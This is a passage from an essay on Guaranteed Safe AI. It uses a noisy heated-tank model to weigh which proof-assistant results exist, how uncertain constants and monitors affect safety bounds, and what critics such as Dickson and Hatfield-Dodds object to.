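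The table grades each ingredient as of November 2026. "Absent" means that there seems to be no published proof.

| Ingredient | Lean | Isabelle or Rocq | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation, normal laws | Core library | Core library (Isabelle) | Probability spaces |
| Maximal inequality at separate steps | Core library | Martingales in a maintained library (Isabelle) | Random processes |
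| Brownian motion with continuous paths | Maintained library | Maintained library (Isabelle) | Random processes |
| Maximal inequality in continuous time | Maintained library | Absent | Stochastic integrals |
| Solution of the equation, with paths for 60 minutes | Standalone repository, unfinished | Absent | Stochastic integrals |
| Itô's formula for $\exp(0.4\,y^2)$ | Standalone repository | Absent | Stochastic integrals |
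| Units | Maintained library, not connected to the rows above | Maintained library (Isabelle) | Physical quantities |
| Thermostat without noise | Absent | Maintained library (Isabelle) | Ordinary differential equations |
| Thermostat with noise | Absent | Absent | Stochastic integrals |
| Bound for uncertain $k$ and $\sigma$ | Absent | Absent | Stochastic integrals |
| Steady temperature in a body | Standalone repository | Absent | Partial differential equations |
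| Temperature changing in space and time, with noise | Absent | Absent | Partial differential equations |
| Decimal bound on $e^{-19.6}$ | Core library | Maintained library (Rocq) | From equations to computed numbers |
| Floating-point program proved against its equation | Absent | Standalone repository (Rocq), for a spring | From equations to computed numbers |

MathFin counts as a standalone repository here because it is essentially one person's project, though Coelho was still extending it in November.

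The noise strength $\sigma$ has the dimension of temperature divided by the square root of time, which a units library with only whole-number exponents can't express. A modeller can use $\sigma^2$ instead, in kelvin squared per minute. Then $kL^2/\sigma^2$ and $kT$ are pure numbers, as they must be to appear inside an exponential.

### A more realistic tank

Nobody knows $k$ and $\sigma$ exactly. With these numbers, a larger $\sigma$ or a smaller $k$ makes the bound worse. If both constants could be off by 20 percent, the worst case is $k=0.08$ and $\sigma=0.6$, and the bound rises from 3 in a billion to 8 in 100,000, a factor of about 26,000.

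The argument still works if $k$ and $\sigma$ change during the run, as long as $k$ never falls below $k_0$, $\sigma$ never exceeds $\sigma_0$, and neither depends on future noise. With $V=\exp(k_0Y^2/\sigma_0^2)$, the average growth rate of $V$ is at most $k_0V$, so $e^{-k_0t}V$ is still a supermartingale, and the bound for constant $k_0$ and $\sigma_0$ holds. This handles Knightian uncertainty about $k$ and $\sigma$ without a general theory of credal sets. MathFin's Itô formula allows the drift and noise strength to vary if both are continuous, so the missing theorem looks well within reach.

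A thermostat is harder because the drift jumps whenever the heater switches, and the Itô formula requires a continuous drift. One could apply the formula separately between consecutive thermometer readings and join the pieces using conditional expectations. Isabelle's AFP has verified thermostats without noise, but the stochastic calculus is in Lean, so combining them would require rebuilding one of the two in the other proof assistant.

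When temperature varies from place to place, the model becomes a heat equation with noise. If the noise is independent from point to point and there are two or more dimensions, the solution is a distribution rather than a function, so the temperature at a point is undefined. A modeller therefore has to assume that nearby points receive similar noise, and measure how similar. None of the three systems seems to contain any of this mathematics.

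### Is mathematics the obstacle?

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI think the main obstacle is the gap between any model and the world. If they are right, filling the gaps in the table would not help much.

Critics and proponents of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework agree that a proof is about a model, and that somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects guarantees at best about rough approximations of how AI systems behave, and only over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, said of the framework in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's authors, answers that the model only needs to be a sound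 over-approximation. For example, a claim that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature.

So the disagreement is about whether an over-approximation can be both sound and useful. In a comment on that reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the idea that this is feasible "risible". The tank example partly supports each side. With errors of 20 percent in both constants, the bound is still 8 in 100,000, which many operators would accept. But if $\sigma$ could be 1 instead of 0.5, the bound rises to 0.67, which is useless, although the true probability is then only about 2 percent.

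Measurement can narrow the range of $\sigma^2$, because squared changes in temperature over short times give an estimate of it. An estimate from 1,000 independent changes falls below 82 percent of the true $\sigma^2$ with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and with 10,000 changes this probability is negligible. If the estimate is 0.25, one can allow for a $\sigma^2$ of up to 0.305, and the bound is then 3 in 10 million. The statistical part of the fit therefore needs little data for a tank, but no amount of past data can prove that the noise will stay the same.

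*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that learn their own world models. For example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor may predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe because it has never met the forklifts there. Delgrange argues that verification is only as reliable as the model's calibration, and proposes updating the calibration continuously and marking such routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange concedes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data don't change.

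Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions well enough. This matters little for the tank. If it starts up to 3 kelvin from the intended temperature, the bound grows by a factor of $e^{3.6}$, to about 1 in 9 million. The objection is much stronger for chaotic systems such as the weather, where small initial differences grow quickly. Dalrymple's original criteria for applications excluded problems dominated by sensitivity to initial conditions, so Dalrymple had partly accepted this objection before Dickson raised it.

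The complaint about short periods is correct for the tank, because the bound grows with time and reaches 1 after 256 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues answer it by verifying a system for a limited period and then again for the next. An operator could read the thermometer every hour and continue only if the temperature is within 3 kelvin of its target, which keeps each hour's risk below 1 in 8 million. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a proof covers only the next two steps of a powerful controller and shows that a simple backup could still return the system to safety.

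Events that the model leaves out altogether are a more serious problem. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, where engineers formally verified properties of the software, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of a Mars mission. Dalrymple and colleagues account for such omissions with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 in a million chance of an event that the tank's equation doesn't cover, such as a stuck valve. Over an hour this adds 6 in 100,000 to the risk, 20,000 times the proved bound. Nobody can prove the 1 in a million, so the final figure depends mostly on an estimate.

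Supporters would add a monitor that compares the running system with its model and switches to a backup if they disagree. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but overlooks this in remarking that they would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns monitors based on certificates like the tank's. If the equation is right, the probability that $e^{-kt}V$ ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. An alarm at this level would sound at a deviation of 4.4 kelvin after 10 minutes and 5.7 kelvin after an hour, well before the deviation reached 8. But it reacts only to large deviations, so it might miss a slow rise in the noise, and a broken thermometer would make it useless.

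Some sceptics think the limits are theoretical as well as practical. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. However, a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly. The framework relies on this by having powerful AI search for a solution and a small program check it. Young's result is more of a problem for AI systems meant to verify themselves without such outside help.

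People who blame the mathematics have a reasonable case too. The 2024 call for proposals attributes part of the problem to modellers being split into groups that don't know each other's abstractions. The table shows a small example of this split, with the thermostat in one proof assistant and the noise in another. Missing theorems can also make a model less realistic. Real draughts come in gusts, so a process with jumps would describe them better than Brownian motion. But MathFin has not yet constructed a process that combines drift, Gaussian noise and jumps, so a modeller who wants a complete proof has to use Brownian motion.

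This part of the obstacle is shrinking quickly. AI systems now write millions of lines of checked proofs in days, though in 2024 Dickson could reasonably doubt that AI would make formal modelling much easier in time. Writing proofs faster doesn't replace physical measurements, such as those of draughts. Ammann's thesis similarly concludes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For the small tank, the remaining theorems are a modest project, and the assumptions about valves and gusts already matter more. For a stirred tank modelled in three dimensions, the mathematics is still a barrier.

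ARIA gave reasons for its move to cybersecurity other than the sceptics' long-standing argument that verifying software is far easier than verifying physical processes, although the move might look like a concession to them. Dalrymple also describes a personal shift away from formal verification in a podcast, and Web Directions' summary of it, *Alignment with Awakening*, doesn't attribute the shift to a failure of world models.

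The sceptics' argument is strongest for the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most, because these involve people. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over a period of years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires a list of sequences rather than a model of the body, but it doesn't protect against pathogens missing from the list. Other commenters asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. Allowing every possible human reaction would be sound, but a verifier would then have to reject nearly everything the system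 might say, because almost any sentence can lead to harm if the reader may respond in any way.
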